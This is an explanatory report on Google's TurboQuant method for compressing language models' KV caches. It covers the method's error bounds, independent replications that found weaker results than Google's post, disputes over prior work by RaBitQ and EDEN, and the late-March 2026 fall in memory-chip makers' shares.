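# TurboQuant, the DeepSeek comparison and the demand for AI memory chips

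## What Google announced and why memory chips were scarce

TurboQuant is a compression method from Google Research. It shrinks the key-value cache (KV cache), the record that an AI language model keeps of the text it has already processed. This cache fills a growing part of the most expensive memory in a data centre. Google publicised the method on 24 March 2026. Within two days, shares in memory-chip makers had fallen, and the press was comparing the episode with January 2025, when an inexpensive model from the Chinese company DeepSeek set off a fall in technology shares.

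Google announced the method in *TurboQuant*, a post on its research blog. Zandieh and Mirrokni (2026) reported that the method cuts the memory needed for the KV cache by a factor of at least six, with no loss of accuracy and no retraining of the model. They also reported a speed-up of up to eight times in one step of the computation, the scoring of earlier text for relevance, compared with using uncompressed 32-bit numbers on an H100, an Nvidia AI processor.

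The algorithm was already eleven months old when the March post appeared. *TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the post, described it on 28 April 2025, with proofs and tests on KV caches. The post publicized the algorithm and reached investors during a severe shortage of memory chips, when some chipmakers' shares had already multiplied in value.

### The KV cache

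A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word. For every token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the model uses a step called attention. It compares the current position with the keys of all the earlier tokens, turns the results into weights, and blends the earlier values in those proportions. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. Zandieh and Mirrokni call the cache a "digital cheat sheet" of frequently used information, which is slightly misleading because an ordinary KV cache holds an entry for every token so far, useful or not.

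Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the size of the cache for one conversation as a product:

bytes = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 stands for keys and values, and the heads are parallel sets of keys and values within a layer. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers with 8 such heads of 128 numbers each. In BF16, a format that uses 16 bits (two bytes) per number, each token takes 327,680 bytes. A conversation of 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, needs 42 GB, and one of a million tokens needs 328 GB. A model's designers settle most of these factors in advance, but the number of tokens grows with use. Quantization, the family of methods to which TurboQuant belongs, reduces the last factor, bytes per number, by storing each number in fewer bits, at some loss of precision.

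The cache shares memory with the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Llama-3-70B's weights take up 140 GB, and an H100 has 80 GB of memory beside its processor. Two H100s can hold the weights with 20 GB to spare, less than half of what the cache for a single 128,000-token conversation needs.

The number of users matters as much as the length of the text, because all users of a model can share one copy of the weights but each conversation needs its own cache. *FlashAccel* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) works through a smaller case, the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B on one H100. The weights take about 64 GB and leave 16 GB free. A request with 8,000 tokens of context needs about 2 GB of cache, so the processor can serve at most eight such requests at once. The processor has to read the weights from memory at every step, and a single read can serve many requests. With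 only eight, much of its computing power sits idle.

Recent AI use has made caches larger in two ways. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate text before they answer, which Singh says pushes a request from about a thousand tokens towards a hundred thousand or even a million. Operators also tend to keep a cache after the answer is finished, in case the user follows up. This can save a lot of computation. According to DeepSeek figures cited by Wang and colleagues, 342 billion of the 608 billion input tokens that its servers handled in a day needed no fresh processing because the cache for them already existed. But efficient reuse may require up to four times as much memory for old caches.

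### Three kinds of chip from shared factories

AI systems need memory with high bandwidth, the amount of data it can deliver per second, as well as large capacity. To generate each new token, the processor has to read the model's weights and the stored keys and values again, and arithmetic speed has grown much faster than memory bandwidth. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors grew by a factor of 80 between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew by a factor of 17.

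The industry's answer is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of up to 16 DRAM chips connected by vertical wiring through the silicon and placed right beside the AI processor. DRAM is the fast memory also used in PCs and phones, and it loses its contents without power. Ordinary server DRAM sits further from the processor, on modules elsewhere in the machine. NAND flash is slower and cheaper per gigabyte, and solid-state drives (SSDs) use it because it keeps its contents without power. Ma and Patterson's rough figures for one unit of each show how much they differ.

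| | HBM | Server DRAM | NAND flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical unit | HBM4 stack | DDR5 module | Flash card |
| Capacity | 48 GB | 64 GB | 4,096 GB |
| Bandwidth | 1,638 GB/s | 51 GB/s | 4 GB/s (reading) |
| Main makers | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron, Kioxia, Sandisk |

SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, Micron and Sandisk are American, and Kioxia is Japanese. SK Hynix leads in HBM. *Total Recall* (Naji and Bilbao, 2026) estimates that it has about 60% of the market for the HBM3 generation. The study comes from William Blair, an investment bank that does or seeks business with companies it covers. Kioxia and Sandisk matter here because they depend on flash and make no HBM.

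The KV cache for a conversation in progress needs HBM, but an operator can move an idle cache to server DRAM or a flash SSD and fetch it back later. In January 2026, Nvidia announced a system for keeping caches on SSDs. On 18 March, six days before Google's post, Micron told investors that this kind of offloading was one of the things speeding up data-centre demand for NAND flash (*Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, 2026). A method that shrinks the cache could therefore, in principle, affect demand for flash as well as HBM.

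The three products also compete for factory capacity. HBM and ordinary DRAM are made from the same silicon wafers, but HBM uses far more wafer per bit. TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026) reports, citing Micron executive Sumit Sadana, that the company gives up about 300 bits of ordinary DRAM for every 100 bits of HBM3E it makes, and that the ratio will approach four to one with the later HBM4E generation. NAND needs different production lines but uses the same scarce cleanroom space, and makers have been giving some of that space to DRAM.

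Memory makers had a financial reason to favour HBM. Naji and Bilbao estimated in January 2026 that it sold for three to four times the price of ordinary DRAM and earned gross margins of 55–65%, compared with a historical 25–45% for DRAM in general. SK Hynix was devoting more than half of its DRAM wafers to HBM. If cloud providers, the companies that run the largest data centres, ordered less HBM, each gigabyte they gave up would free enough wafer to make about three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, provided the makers kept their production lines running.

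### The shortage that began in 2025

The shortage came partly from the glut before it. In early 2023, DRAM stocks averaged 31 weeks of supply, according to Cyprus Mail's *Chip crunch* (2025). Memory makers were losing money and were reluctant to build new factories. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street thinks memory is AI's golden ticket*, reports that Willy Shih of Harvard Business School spoke at about that time with a memory executive who was waiting for the right point in the cycle to start on a factory. Shih thinks the right time to start was then. A new factory takes at least two years, and the large makers do not expect volume production from theirs before late 2027 or 2028.

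Meanwhile, the makers were shifting existing capacity to HBM, which had become very profitable in the rush to build AI data centres after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a memory chip supply crisis* (2025), which draws on interviews with almost 40 people, adds a second motive. Chinese firms such as ChangXin were competing hard in cheaper DRAM, so Samsung and SK Hynix moved quickly to higher-end chips. Samsung and Micron both told customers that they would stop supplying DDR4, an older type. These shifts came as demand for ordinary DRAM was rising. Data-centre operators were starting to replace servers from the 2017–2018 boom, PCs were due for replacement, and phones sold better than forecast.

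In October 2025, OpenAI signed initial deals with Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 wafers a month by 2029. The chairman of SK Hynix's parent company said this was about double the world's HBM output at the time. That same month, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta asked Micron for as much memory as it could deliver, at any price, according to two people cited by Reuters. Less than six months later, Google publicized TurboQuant as a way to use less memory. Suppliers had two to four weeks' worth of DRAM in stock by October 2025, down from 13 to 17 weeks' worth in late 2024.

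Some of this demand was probably inflated. Tobey Gonnerman, president of the chip distributor Fusion Worldwide, described customers placing double and triple orders, as buyers had done in earlier shortages. Such orders can disappear quickly when market sentiment changes. In *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?*, Burch (2026) goes much further and suggests that OpenAI may be cornering supply to keep AI models off people's own devices. Burch bases this on a calculation that OpenAI's largest planned cluster needs about 3 million wafers, while the deals would bring it 10.8 million a year. This is weak evidence of hoarding because, by Burch's account, the makers would not reach such volumes until close to 2029, so we can infer little from the deals about how many wafers OpenAI was taking in early 2026.

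### Contract prices, spot prices and shares

Memory chips are sold at contract prices and spot prices. Large buyers negotiate a contract price with the maker for a period, commonly a quarter. The spot price is what a buyer pays a distributor or trader for a smaller lot right away. Spot prices can change very fast. In late 2025, a component trader in Shenzhen told Reuters that distributors' quotes, which had once stood for a month, now expired daily and sometimes hourly. Contract prices change when the parties next negotiate. They are usually the better guide to what the makers earn because they cover the biggest customers' purchases.

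Spot prices for DRAM rose first. In April 2025 they were only 4% higher than a year before, but by September they had nearly tripled over twelve months. Contract prices followed. Those for conventional DRAM, which is all DRAM except HBM, rose 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to figures from TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, in I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. TrendForce at first expected a further rise of 55–60% in the first quarter of 2026. On 2 February it raised that forecast to 90–95% and its forecast for NAND flash to 55–60%, according to its *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026). With the raised forecast, conventional DRAM contract prices would almost triple over the two quarters. Samsung later reported that its memory prices had risen 90% in the first quarter, which is consistent with TrendForce's DRAM forecast.

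Nearly all of the makers' extra income came from these prices. In the quarter that Micron reported on 18 March, DRAM revenue was 74% higher than in the previous quarter, although the company shipped only a few per cent more bits. Total revenue had almost tripled in a year to $23.9 billion, and the gross margin was 75%. Although the industry had turned to HBM, Micron's unit for phones and PCs earned a higher margin (79%) than its cloud memory unit (74%). At Micron at least, scarcity had made ordinary memory so expensive that the margin advantage of serving AI customers had shrunk or disappeared.

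Investors had bid up memory chip makers' shares accordingly. By late October 2025 Samsung had risen more than 80% since the start of the year, Micron 140% and SK Hynix 170%. From September 2025 to February 2026, SK Hynix gained more than 150%, Kioxia more than 270% and Sandisk nearly 1,000%, according to Burch. Samsung and SK Hynix were up more than 50% in 2026 when trading closed on 25 March, according to Catenaa's *Memory Chip Losses Deepen As Google Publicized Breakthrough* (2026).

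Valuations like these depended on how long the shortage would last, and the industry disagreed about that. SK Hynix had told analysts to expect a shortfall through late 2027. The research firm TechInsights was forecasting a chip industry downturn that same year because it considered this an ordinary shortage, lasting a year or two. Anything that seemed likely to reduce the need for memory would support TechInsights' view.

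### The question in dispute

TurboQuant might or might not reduce demand for HBM, depending on how operators used the memory it freed. The H100 in the earlier example can hold caches for eight requests in 16 GB. If each cache shrank to a sixth of its size, the same memory would hold 48, leaving aside other limits on the processor's speed. An operator with a fixed number of users could then serve them with fewer processors and buy less HBM. An operator with more customers than it can serve would keep all its processors and use the freed memory to serve more of them. A third might offer each user a conversation six times as long, which would fill the memory again.

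In March 2026 most large buyers looked like the second operator. Micron expected supply to limit sales of both DRAM and NAND that year, and conditions to stay tight beyond it. But share prices also reflect the years after that, when the new factories are open and buyers may no longer have to wait for chips. Investors therefore had to judge whether needing less memory for each task would mean buying less memory in total, which they could not determine from the size of a cache or the state of the order books.

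## How TurboQuant compresses the KV cache, and how much memory it saves

TurboQuant stores each number in the KV cache in about 3 bits, instead of the 16 used by the usual format, BF16. Three bits can represent only eight different values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits, so accuracy depends on choosing those eight well. The method also has to compress keys and values immediately, because the model adds new ones to the cache with every token.

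Many older quantization methods divide the numbers into small blocks and store a scale for each block, which the software uses to convert the eight levels back into approximate values. Zandieh and Mirrokni write in the blog post that these constants add one or two bits per number, which is a lot when the target is three. Other methods fit their levels to sample data beforehand, which takes time. TurboQuant can use one precomputed set of levels for every vector because it rotates the vectors first.

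### Rotation and rounding

In Llama-3-70B, each head's key is a vector of 128 numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction in 128-dimensional space. A few of these numbers can be much larger than the others. Quantization levels spaced widely enough to cover the large numbers would be too coarse for the rest.

The algorithm in the paper by Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues first stores each vector's length separately and rescales the vector to length 1. It then multiplies every vector by the same random rotation matrix, which the software generates once. The rotation leaves lengths and angles unchanged but mixes the coordinates, so a few large ones no longer stand out.

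After a random rotation, each coordinate follows the same Beta distribution whatever the original vector was. As the number of dimensions d grows, this distribution approaches a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1/d. With 128 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.09. The coordinates also become almost independent of each other, so rounding them one at a time loses little.

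Because the distribution is known in advance, TurboQuant can compute the best levels before any data arrive. It uses the Lloyd–Max algorithm, a standard procedure from the 1960s that minimises the average squared rounding error. At 2 bits, the four levels are ±0.453 and ±1.51, each divided by √d. For d = 128 dimensions, they are ±0.040 and ±0.133, so a coordinate of 0.05 is rounded to 0.040. For each coordinate, the cache stores only the 2-bit index of its level. To recover the vector, the software looks up the levels, reverses the rotation and restores the length.

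Google's post calls this stage PolarQuant and describes it as converting coordinates into distances and angles. The paper's algorithm has no such conversion, and the paper treats PolarQuant as a separate method to compare against.

### The 1-bit correction

Attention scores each key by taking its inner product with the query, a vector for the current position. The inner product is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Rounding to the nearest level makes these scores too small on average. With 1 bit per coordinate, the average score is 2/π, or about 64 per cent, of the true one. The bias shrinks as the number of bits rises.

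The paper therefore adds a second version of TurboQuant that reserves one bit for a correction. Given 3 bits, it rounds with 2 and computes the residual, the difference between the original vector and the rounded one. It then multiplies the residual by a matrix of random numbers and keeps only the sign of each result, plus the residual's length. This step is called QJL, after the Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform. TurboQuant uses the signs and the length to estimate how much the residual would have added to any score, and Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues prove that the corrected scores are right on average.

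They are also noisier, and attention is sensitive to noise. It turns scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and scales the results to sum to one. An overestimated score therefore gains more weight than an equally underestimated score loses. The scaling would cancel this effect if all keys were equally noisy, but they generally are not. D'Alberto (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant*, tested the correction on several artificial distributions of keys. Using all 4 bits per number to round the keys kept the attention weights 2.25 times closer to the originals than using three and leaving the last for the correction, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The correction does less harm to values, because attention only averages them.

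People who use TurboQuant on KV caches have tended to skip this correction step. Gao, Gou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting RaBitQ and TurboQuant*, left it out of their cache tests. They note that the TurboQuant paper doesn't specify which version its cache tests used, and they cite the documentation of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, which warns about the correction. Patel and Joshi (2026), in *PolyKV*, also used TurboQuant's rounding without the correction, and only for the values. They stored keys at 8 bits and values at 3, which made the cache 2.91 times smaller.

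### What the error bound means

For a vector of length 1 and b bits per coordinate, the paper's main theorem concerns the version without the correction:

average squared error ≤ (√3 × π / 2) × 1/4^b ≈ 2.7 / 4^b

The average is over random rotations, and the bound holds for any vector. Each additional bit divides the bound by four. Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues also prove that no quantizer can keep the error below 1/4^b on every vector. TurboQuant's error is therefore at most 2.7 times the theoretical minimum.

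At low bit counts, TurboQuant's error is closer to the minimum than that. *Block-Sphere Vector Quantization*, a paper from May 2026, recomputed the error at 3 bits as 0.0345, against a minimum of 1/64, or about 0.016. A squared error of 0.0345 means that the recovered vector typically misses the original by almost a fifth of the original's length. At 4 bits, the paper gives an error of 0.0095.

Each extra bit per number cuts the error by a factor of four, so a factor of 2.7 in error corresponds to about 0.7 bits. A perfect general-purpose quantizer could save at most that much more per number, so this line of research won't shrink caches tenfold again. The minimum error applies to worst-case vectors, though. Real keys have structure, and a method fitted to a particular model could exploit it.

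The theorem also covers only vectors, so it takes experiments to show whether a model still answers correctly when every key is off by a fifth.

### Google's tests on small models

Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues ran most of their cache tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters. In the needle-in-a-haystack test, they hid a sentence in documents of 4,000 to 104,000 tokens and asked the model to find it. When TurboQuant compressed the cache to a quarter of its normal size, the model did exactly as well as with the full cache. It did worse with SnapKV and PyramidKV, which discard tokens that seem unimportant, and with KIVI, a quantization method from 2024.

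The other test was LongBench-E, a collection of tasks such as answering questions about documents, summarizing and completing code.

| Method | Bits per number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed cache | 16 | 50.06 |
| KIVI | 5 | 50.16 |
| PolarQuant | 3.9 | 49.78 |
| TurboQuant | 3.5 | 50.06 |
| KIVI | 3 | 48.50 |
| TurboQuant | 2.5 | 49.44 |

TurboQuant matched the uncompressed cache's score at 3.5 bits and lost 0.6 points at 2.5 bits, with the largest fall in summarizing, from 26.55 to 24.80. KIVI at 5 bits scored above the uncompressed cache, so a difference of a tenth of a point is probably noise. KIVI had a small advantage because it left the tokens the model generated uncompressed, while TurboQuant compressed them too. Two years before investors heard of TurboQuant, KIVI at 5 bits already gave a 3.2-fold saving with no visible loss.

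The bit counts are fractional because some coordinates are stored with more bits than others. For the 2.5-bit setting, the paper describes 32 coordinates at 3 bits and 96 at 2 bits, but that averages 2.25 bits. Gao and colleagues reach 2.5 by also counting two 16-bit scaling factors per key.

Gao and colleagues repeated both tests. Several of them created RaBitQ, a competing quantizer, so they have an interest in the result. They had to repair Google's released code, which depended on an unpublished component and never set up the quantizer for values. In their needle test, the uncompressed model scored 0.987 out of 1. TurboQuant scored 0.962 at the 3.5-bit setting and 0.709 at the 2.5-bit setting, where it failed mostly on documents of more than 32,000 tokens. RaBitQ scored 0.977 and 0.951 at the same settings. On LongBench-E, TurboQuant lost 2.6 points at the 2.5-bit setting, four times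 the loss in Google's table.

Those labels describe only the keys. Gao and colleagues stored the values at 2 bits in every setting, so their 3.5-bit setting averages about 2.75 bits, a compression of almost six times. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore find a hidden sentence with a small loss in accuracy at close to Google's headline compression figure.

### The sixfold and eightfold figures

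Zandieh and Mirrokni's post reports that TurboQuant shrinks the cache at least sixfold and stores it in 3 bits with no loss of accuracy. These two figures don't agree if the cache starts at 16 bits, because going from 16 bits to 3 is a 5.3-fold reduction. At 3.5 bits, where the paper reports full quality, the reduction is 4.6-fold. Only the 2.5-bit setting exceeds sixfold, at 6.4, and the paper reports "marginal quality degradation" there. The paper states lower reductions than the post: fourfold for the needle test, at least 4.5-fold for LongBench and more than fivefold in its introduction.

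Google measured the eightfold speed-up against a baseline even more favourable to TurboQuant, comparing 4-bit keys with 32-bit keys. Scoring keys consists largely of reading them from memory, so an eightfold speed-up is about what one would expect from keys one-eighth the size. By the same reasoning, the gain would be at most fourfold over ordinary 16-bit keys and twofold over 8-bit keys. Scoring is also only one part of producing a token, so a chatbot's answers should speed up by less than eightfold.

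### The vLLM study

By May 2026 vLLM included TurboQuant as an option. That month, in *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, Kurtić, Goin and Marques of Red Hat AI tested it on larger models and harder tasks than Google had. They used Llama-3.3-70B, two versions of Qwen3-30B (one that answers directly and one that reasons at length first) and MiniMax-M2.7, which has more than 200 billion parameters.

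Kurtić and colleagues used five benchmarks. MRCR tests whether a model can retrieve the right item from a very long conversation. The other four require long reasoning: AIME25 and MATH500 in mathematics, GPQA Diamond in science, and LiveCodeBench in programming. They ran each test five or ten times and averaged the results.

They compared four variants of TurboQuant with BF16 and with FP8, an 8-bit format that recent processors such as the H100 handle directly. In the variants' names, the numbers after k and v are the bits used for keys and values, and "nc" means that the length of the recovered vector is corrected.

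| Cache format | Bits (keys / values) | Retrieval score, Qwen3-30B | Reasoning, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 / 16 | 45.8 | baseline |
| FP8 | 8 / 8 | 43.1 | over 98% of baseline |
| k8v4 | 8 / 4 | 43.0 | over 98% of baseline |
| 4bit-nc | 4 / 4 | 42.3 | 96% of baseline |
| k3v4-nc | 3 / 4 | 33.5 | drops of about 20 points |
| 3bit-nc | 3 / 3 | 31.2 | drops of about 20 points |

Kurtić and colleagues treat FP8 and k8v4 as equal to BF16 on retrieval because the differences are within the variation between runs. With 3-bit keys, the score falls by roughly 30 per cent, mostly on conversations of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. The loss is similar with 3-bit and 4-bit values, which suggests that it comes mainly from the keys, as D'Alberto's analysis of softmax would predict.

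The 20-point drops in reasoning came on the hardest tests, AIME25 and LiveCodeBench. On the much easier MATH500, the loss was about 4 points. The largest model lost less, but its 3-bit variants still dropped by up to 8 points. Llama-3.3-70B also lost up to 8 points on retrieval at 64,000 tokens, the longest length tested for that model.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in Google's post of "zero accuracy loss" at 3 bits. The tasks probably explain the difference. In LongBench and the needle test, a model reads a long text and writes a short answer. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens, stores each one in compressed form and relies on all of them as it continues, so errors have more chances to accumulate. Compression works worst on reasoning tasks, which are also one of the main reasons caches have grown.

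TurboQuant was also slower, because the software has to convert the stored numbers back to BF16 before it can compute attention. FP8 needs no conversion because the processor can calculate in it directly. In a throughput test, FP8 matched BF16, while TurboQuant produced 73 to 80 per cent as many tokens per second as BF16 on Qwen3-30B and 66 to 75 per cent as many on Llama-3.3-70B. The 3-bit variant was the slowest on both models.

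TurboQuant helped most when memory ran out. Kurtić and colleagues sent a burst of requests to Llama-3.3-70B running on four H100s. With BF16, the cache filled up, later requests had to wait, and the slowest 1 per cent waited about 17 seconds or more for their first token. Every TurboQuant variant cut that to less than 3.5 seconds, because more requests fitted into memory at once. But FP8 cut it to about 1.3 seconds. FP8 also generated each token almost twice as fast as BF16, while the TurboQuant variants were 1.5 to 2.5 times slower.

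Kurtić and colleagues conclude that FP8 remains the best default. They consider the 4-bit variant useful where memory is the main constraint, such as on small devices, and advise against using the 3-bit variants without careful testing.

### FP8 as the baseline

FP8 already halves the cache, so for an operator who uses it, the gain from switching to TurboQuant is much smaller than any figure in Google's post. In the vLLM study, FP8 fitted twice as much cache as BF16 into the same memory, and TurboQuant's 4-bit variant fitted up to 3.4 times as much as BF16, or 1.7 times as much as FP8. The largest capacity of any variant on Qwen3-30B was 3.7 times that of BF16, which is less than double that of FP8.

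The measured capacities are also lower than the number of bits alone would suggest, which is 4 times the uncompressed capacity for the 4-bit variant and 5.3 times for the 3-bit one. One likely reason is that vLLM leaves the first two and last two layers uncompressed. In a model with 80 layers, that alone raises the 3-bit variant's average to 3.65 bits and lowers its compression from 5.3 times to 4.4. The effect is larger in models with fewer layers. The stored lengths also take up some space.

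Lower speed can reduce the saving. If TurboQuant cuts a processor's output by a quarter, an operator whose processors are already busy needs a third more of them to produce the same number of tokens, each with its own HBM. Compression saves hardware only where memory limits the number of requests a processor can handle.

Long sessions with AI agents may be such a case, because the cache that the operator keeps between rounds grows with each one. *UltraQuant* (2026) presents another 4-bit cache format and compares it with FP8 on AMD processors in this kind of work. FP8 slowed down once the accumulated context outgrew the memory available for caches, while the 4-bit cache still fitted and stayed fast. Going from 8 bits to 4 can therefore be worthwhile, and the slowdown in vLLM may be due as much to the particular method and software as to 4-bit storage in general.

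TurboQuant did not do much better in later comparisons. *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (July 2026) rates it as less robust than another quantization method and attributes extra computation to its rotation and correction steps.

### Total memory for one user and for ten

These ratios apply only to the cache. An operator must also buy memory for the model's weights, which TurboQuant does not compress. The following example is the author's own arithmetic and again uses Llama-3-70B, which has 140 GB of weights. A 131,072-token conversation needs 43 GB of cache in BF16, or 8 GB at 3 bits, ignoring stored lengths and uncompressed layers. The row for 4-bit TurboQuant uses the 3.4-fold capacity from the vLLM study.

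| Cache format | Weights and cache, one user | Weights and cache, ten users |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 183 GB | 569 GB |
| FP8 | 161 GB | 355 GB |
| 4-bit TurboQuant, as measured | 153 GB | 266 GB |
| 3 bits, ideal | 148 GB | 221 GB |

Compressing the KV cache from BF16 to 3 bits reduces total memory by 19 per cent for one user and by 61 per cent for ten users, who share one copy of the weights. With more users, the saving would approach 81 per cent, the reduction in the cache itself.

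Compared with FP8, ideal 3-bit storage saves 8 per cent of memory for one user and 38 per cent for ten. The 4-bit variant, which loses much less accuracy, saves 5 per cent and 25 per cent respectively. Counting memory alone, serving ten users takes eight 80 GB H100s with BF16, five with FP8 and four with 4-bit TurboQuant.

Ten conversations of this length are a favourable case for compression. If each of the ten users had only 8,000 tokens of context, their caches would together take 26 GB, and going from BF16 to 3 bits would save 13 per cent of total memory. Operators with many long conversations have the most to gain, but they also have the strongest reason to have adopted FP8 already.

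### Disputes over credit and fair comparison

Two groups of researchers say that TurboQuant repeats their earlier work. Jianyang Gao, the first author of RaBitQ, made the complaint public in March 2026. In *TurboQuant and RaBitQ*, Gao objects that RaBitQ had already combined random rotation with quantization in 2024, and that the TurboQuant paper describes RaBitQ without mentioning the rotation. The TurboQuant team knew the method by January 2025, when it asked for help with a Python version. Gao says that Zandieh, of the TurboQuant team, promised to correct other points after the conference that had accepted the paper, but declined to discuss the similarity, saying that random rotation is a standard technique.

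Gao's complaint about the speed comparison is more clear-cut. The paper reports that TurboQuant quantized 100,000 vectors of 1,536 dimensions in 0.0013 seconds and RaBitQ in 2,268 seconds. But the team had run TurboQuant on an A100, an Nvidia AI processor, and its own Python translation of RaBitQ on a single core of an ordinary processor. The paper did not disclose the single core, but Majid Daliri, its second author, confirmed it in an email that Gao quotes. With both methods on an A100, Gao and colleagues found RaBitQ 1.2 to 1.8 times faster, and TurboQuant up to about a hundred times slower than its paper reports. According to BestHub's *TurboQuant’s Alleged Misconduct*, the TurboQuant authors replied that running time was irrelevant to their main claim.

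The second group created DRIVE (2021) and EDEN (2022), methods for compressing the data that computers exchange when they train a model together. Ben-Basat, Ben-Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work*, show that TurboQuant without the 1-bit correction is EDEN with one setting fixed. Both rotate the vector, round with the same Lloyd–Max levels and rotate back. EDEN then multiplies the result by a scale chosen for each vector, while TurboQuant fixes this scale at 1.

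This scale makes little difference for KV caches. With 128 dimensions, EDEN's error is 1.5 per cent lower than TurboQuant's at 3 bits and 2.3 per cent lower at 4. The gap is much wider for the version of TurboQuant with the correction. EDEN can also produce unbiased scores by using a different scale, and these are more accurate with 2 bits than TurboQuant's are with 3.

Outside comparisons of TurboQuant and RaBitQ are mixed. *Block-Sphere Vector Quantization* calculates that TurboQuant and EDEN recover vectors with a smaller squared error than RaBitQ at 1 to 4 bits. *VQ-bench* (2026) compares 14 quantizers on five sets of vectors used in search and finds that EDEN and an extended RaBitQ are the most consistent, while TurboQuant is good but ranks below them. Tim Dettmers, a quantization researcher whose earlier work the TurboQuant paper cites, wrote on X in May 2026 that several researchers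 had failed to replicate the paper and that TurboQuant was "not a competitive method" (Dettmers, 2026).

The dispute over credit bears on how much of this was new to the memory market in March 2026. The rotation and the rounding levels had been public since 2022, and KIVI had been compressing caches since 2024. Chip buyers could already have known for some time that a cache needs far fewer than 16 bits per number.

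### Adoption

Operators who run their own models can turn on TurboQuant in vLLM with a single setting. In May 2026 the setting worked only with standard attention. It did not work with models that already keep a smaller cache because some of their layers look back over only a limited window of text.

There is much less evidence of use in large commercial services. Zandieh and Mirrokni name Google's Gemini models as a major application but do not report that Gemini runs on TurboQuant. The code that accompanied the paper was a research prototype, so a company that wanted to use the method at scale would have had to write its own fast version or rely on one from a project such as vLLM. vLLM's own testers recommend FP8.

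## The fall in memory shares in March 2026 and the split between chip types

Google's post appeared on Tuesday 24 March, and memory shares in New York fell the next day. Memory shares in Seoul and Tokyo, where trading ends before New York opens, fell on Thursday. Micron lost 30% of its value in the eight trading days to Monday 30 March. TurboQuant can explain only part of that loss, because Micron's shares began to fall on 19 March, the day after the company reported record results and five days before the post.

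### Prices from 25 to 30 March

These are changes at the close, except for the Korean figures for 30 March, which are from 2.31 in the afternoon.

| | Wed 25 March | Thu 26 March | Fri 27 March | Mon 30 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | −3.40% | −6.97% | almost unchanged | −9.88% |
| Sandisk | −3.50% | −11.02% | – | about −7% |
| SK Hynix | – | −6.23% | −1.18% | −4.66% |
| Samsung | – | −4.71% | −0.22% | −2.06% |
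| Kioxia | – | −5.7% | – | – |

According to Financial News' *Only one-sixth the memory?* (2026), Micron and Sandisk both closed about 3.5% lower on Wednesday, and the two Korean makers then lost 5 to 6% on Thursday. Sandisk and Micron fell more steeply in New York later that day, losing 11% and 7% respectively, according to Financial News' *Will TurboQuant Burst the Semiconductor Bubble?* (2026).

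Some press reports gave the day's lowest price and others gave the closing price. Kioxia, for instance, was down 6.4% at one point on Thursday and closed 5.7% lower, according to the Japanese reports collected in Morning Espresso's *Alpha Signal* (2026), a market newsletter.

In Seoul on Friday, SK Hynix fell by more than 5% during the day and Samsung by more than 4%, and both then recovered. Wallstreetcn's *After two consecutive days of sharp declines, the memory sector begins to* (2026) reported that Samsung had recovered all its losses and that SK Hynix was largely back to where it had been before the sell-off. That was roughly true of Friday's losses, but not of Thursday's. Samsung ended Friday 5% below its Wednesday close and SK Hynix 7% below, according to closing prices in DigitalToday, a Korean news site. Kioxia fell 8.9% in less than half an hour of early trading on Friday, according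 to another alert from Morning Espresso.

On Monday Micron fell by nearly 10%, its largest one-day loss of the period. Sandisk lost 7%, and the hard-disk makers Western Digital and Seagate lost 9% and 4.6%. Reporters disagreed on the reason. Malik (2026), in *MU, SNDK, WDC, STX*, cited both TurboQuant and a wider sell-off in technology shares in the headline. AllMind AI's *Micron stock sinks 10%, further cratering in post-earnings sell-off* attributed the drop to the results of 18 March and to rising oil prices.

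### Other reasons to sell

Micron's shares began to fall after the company said on 18 March that it would invest more than $25 billion in the fiscal year to August and raise that by more than $10 billion the year after. Analysts had expected $22.4 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026). *Micron shares fall on expanded plans despite strong AI earnings* (Jose and Lamba, 2026) reported that the plan unnerved investors. The shares dropped about 6% during trading on 19 March and closed 3.78% lower, at $444.27, according to AllMind AI's *Stock Market Today, March 19*. Factory spending costs a memory maker money now and adds to supply later. It could worry investors for much the same reason as TurboQuant, because either might end the shortage sooner.

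Micron's shares fell from about $462 on 18 March to $322 on the 30th, and nearly half of that $140 loss had happened by the close on the 24th, the day of Google's post. The shares closed at about $396 that day and lost about $40 over the next two days, reaching $355 on the 26th. After a small gain on Friday, they fell another $35 on Monday. These figures are based on a price and percentage in Benzinga's *Memory Stocks Slide As Google's New AI Efficiency Breakthrough May Slash Data* (2026), which give the closing price on 24 March, and on the total fall of 30.3% reported in Financial News' *Memory stocks such as Micron surge* (2026).

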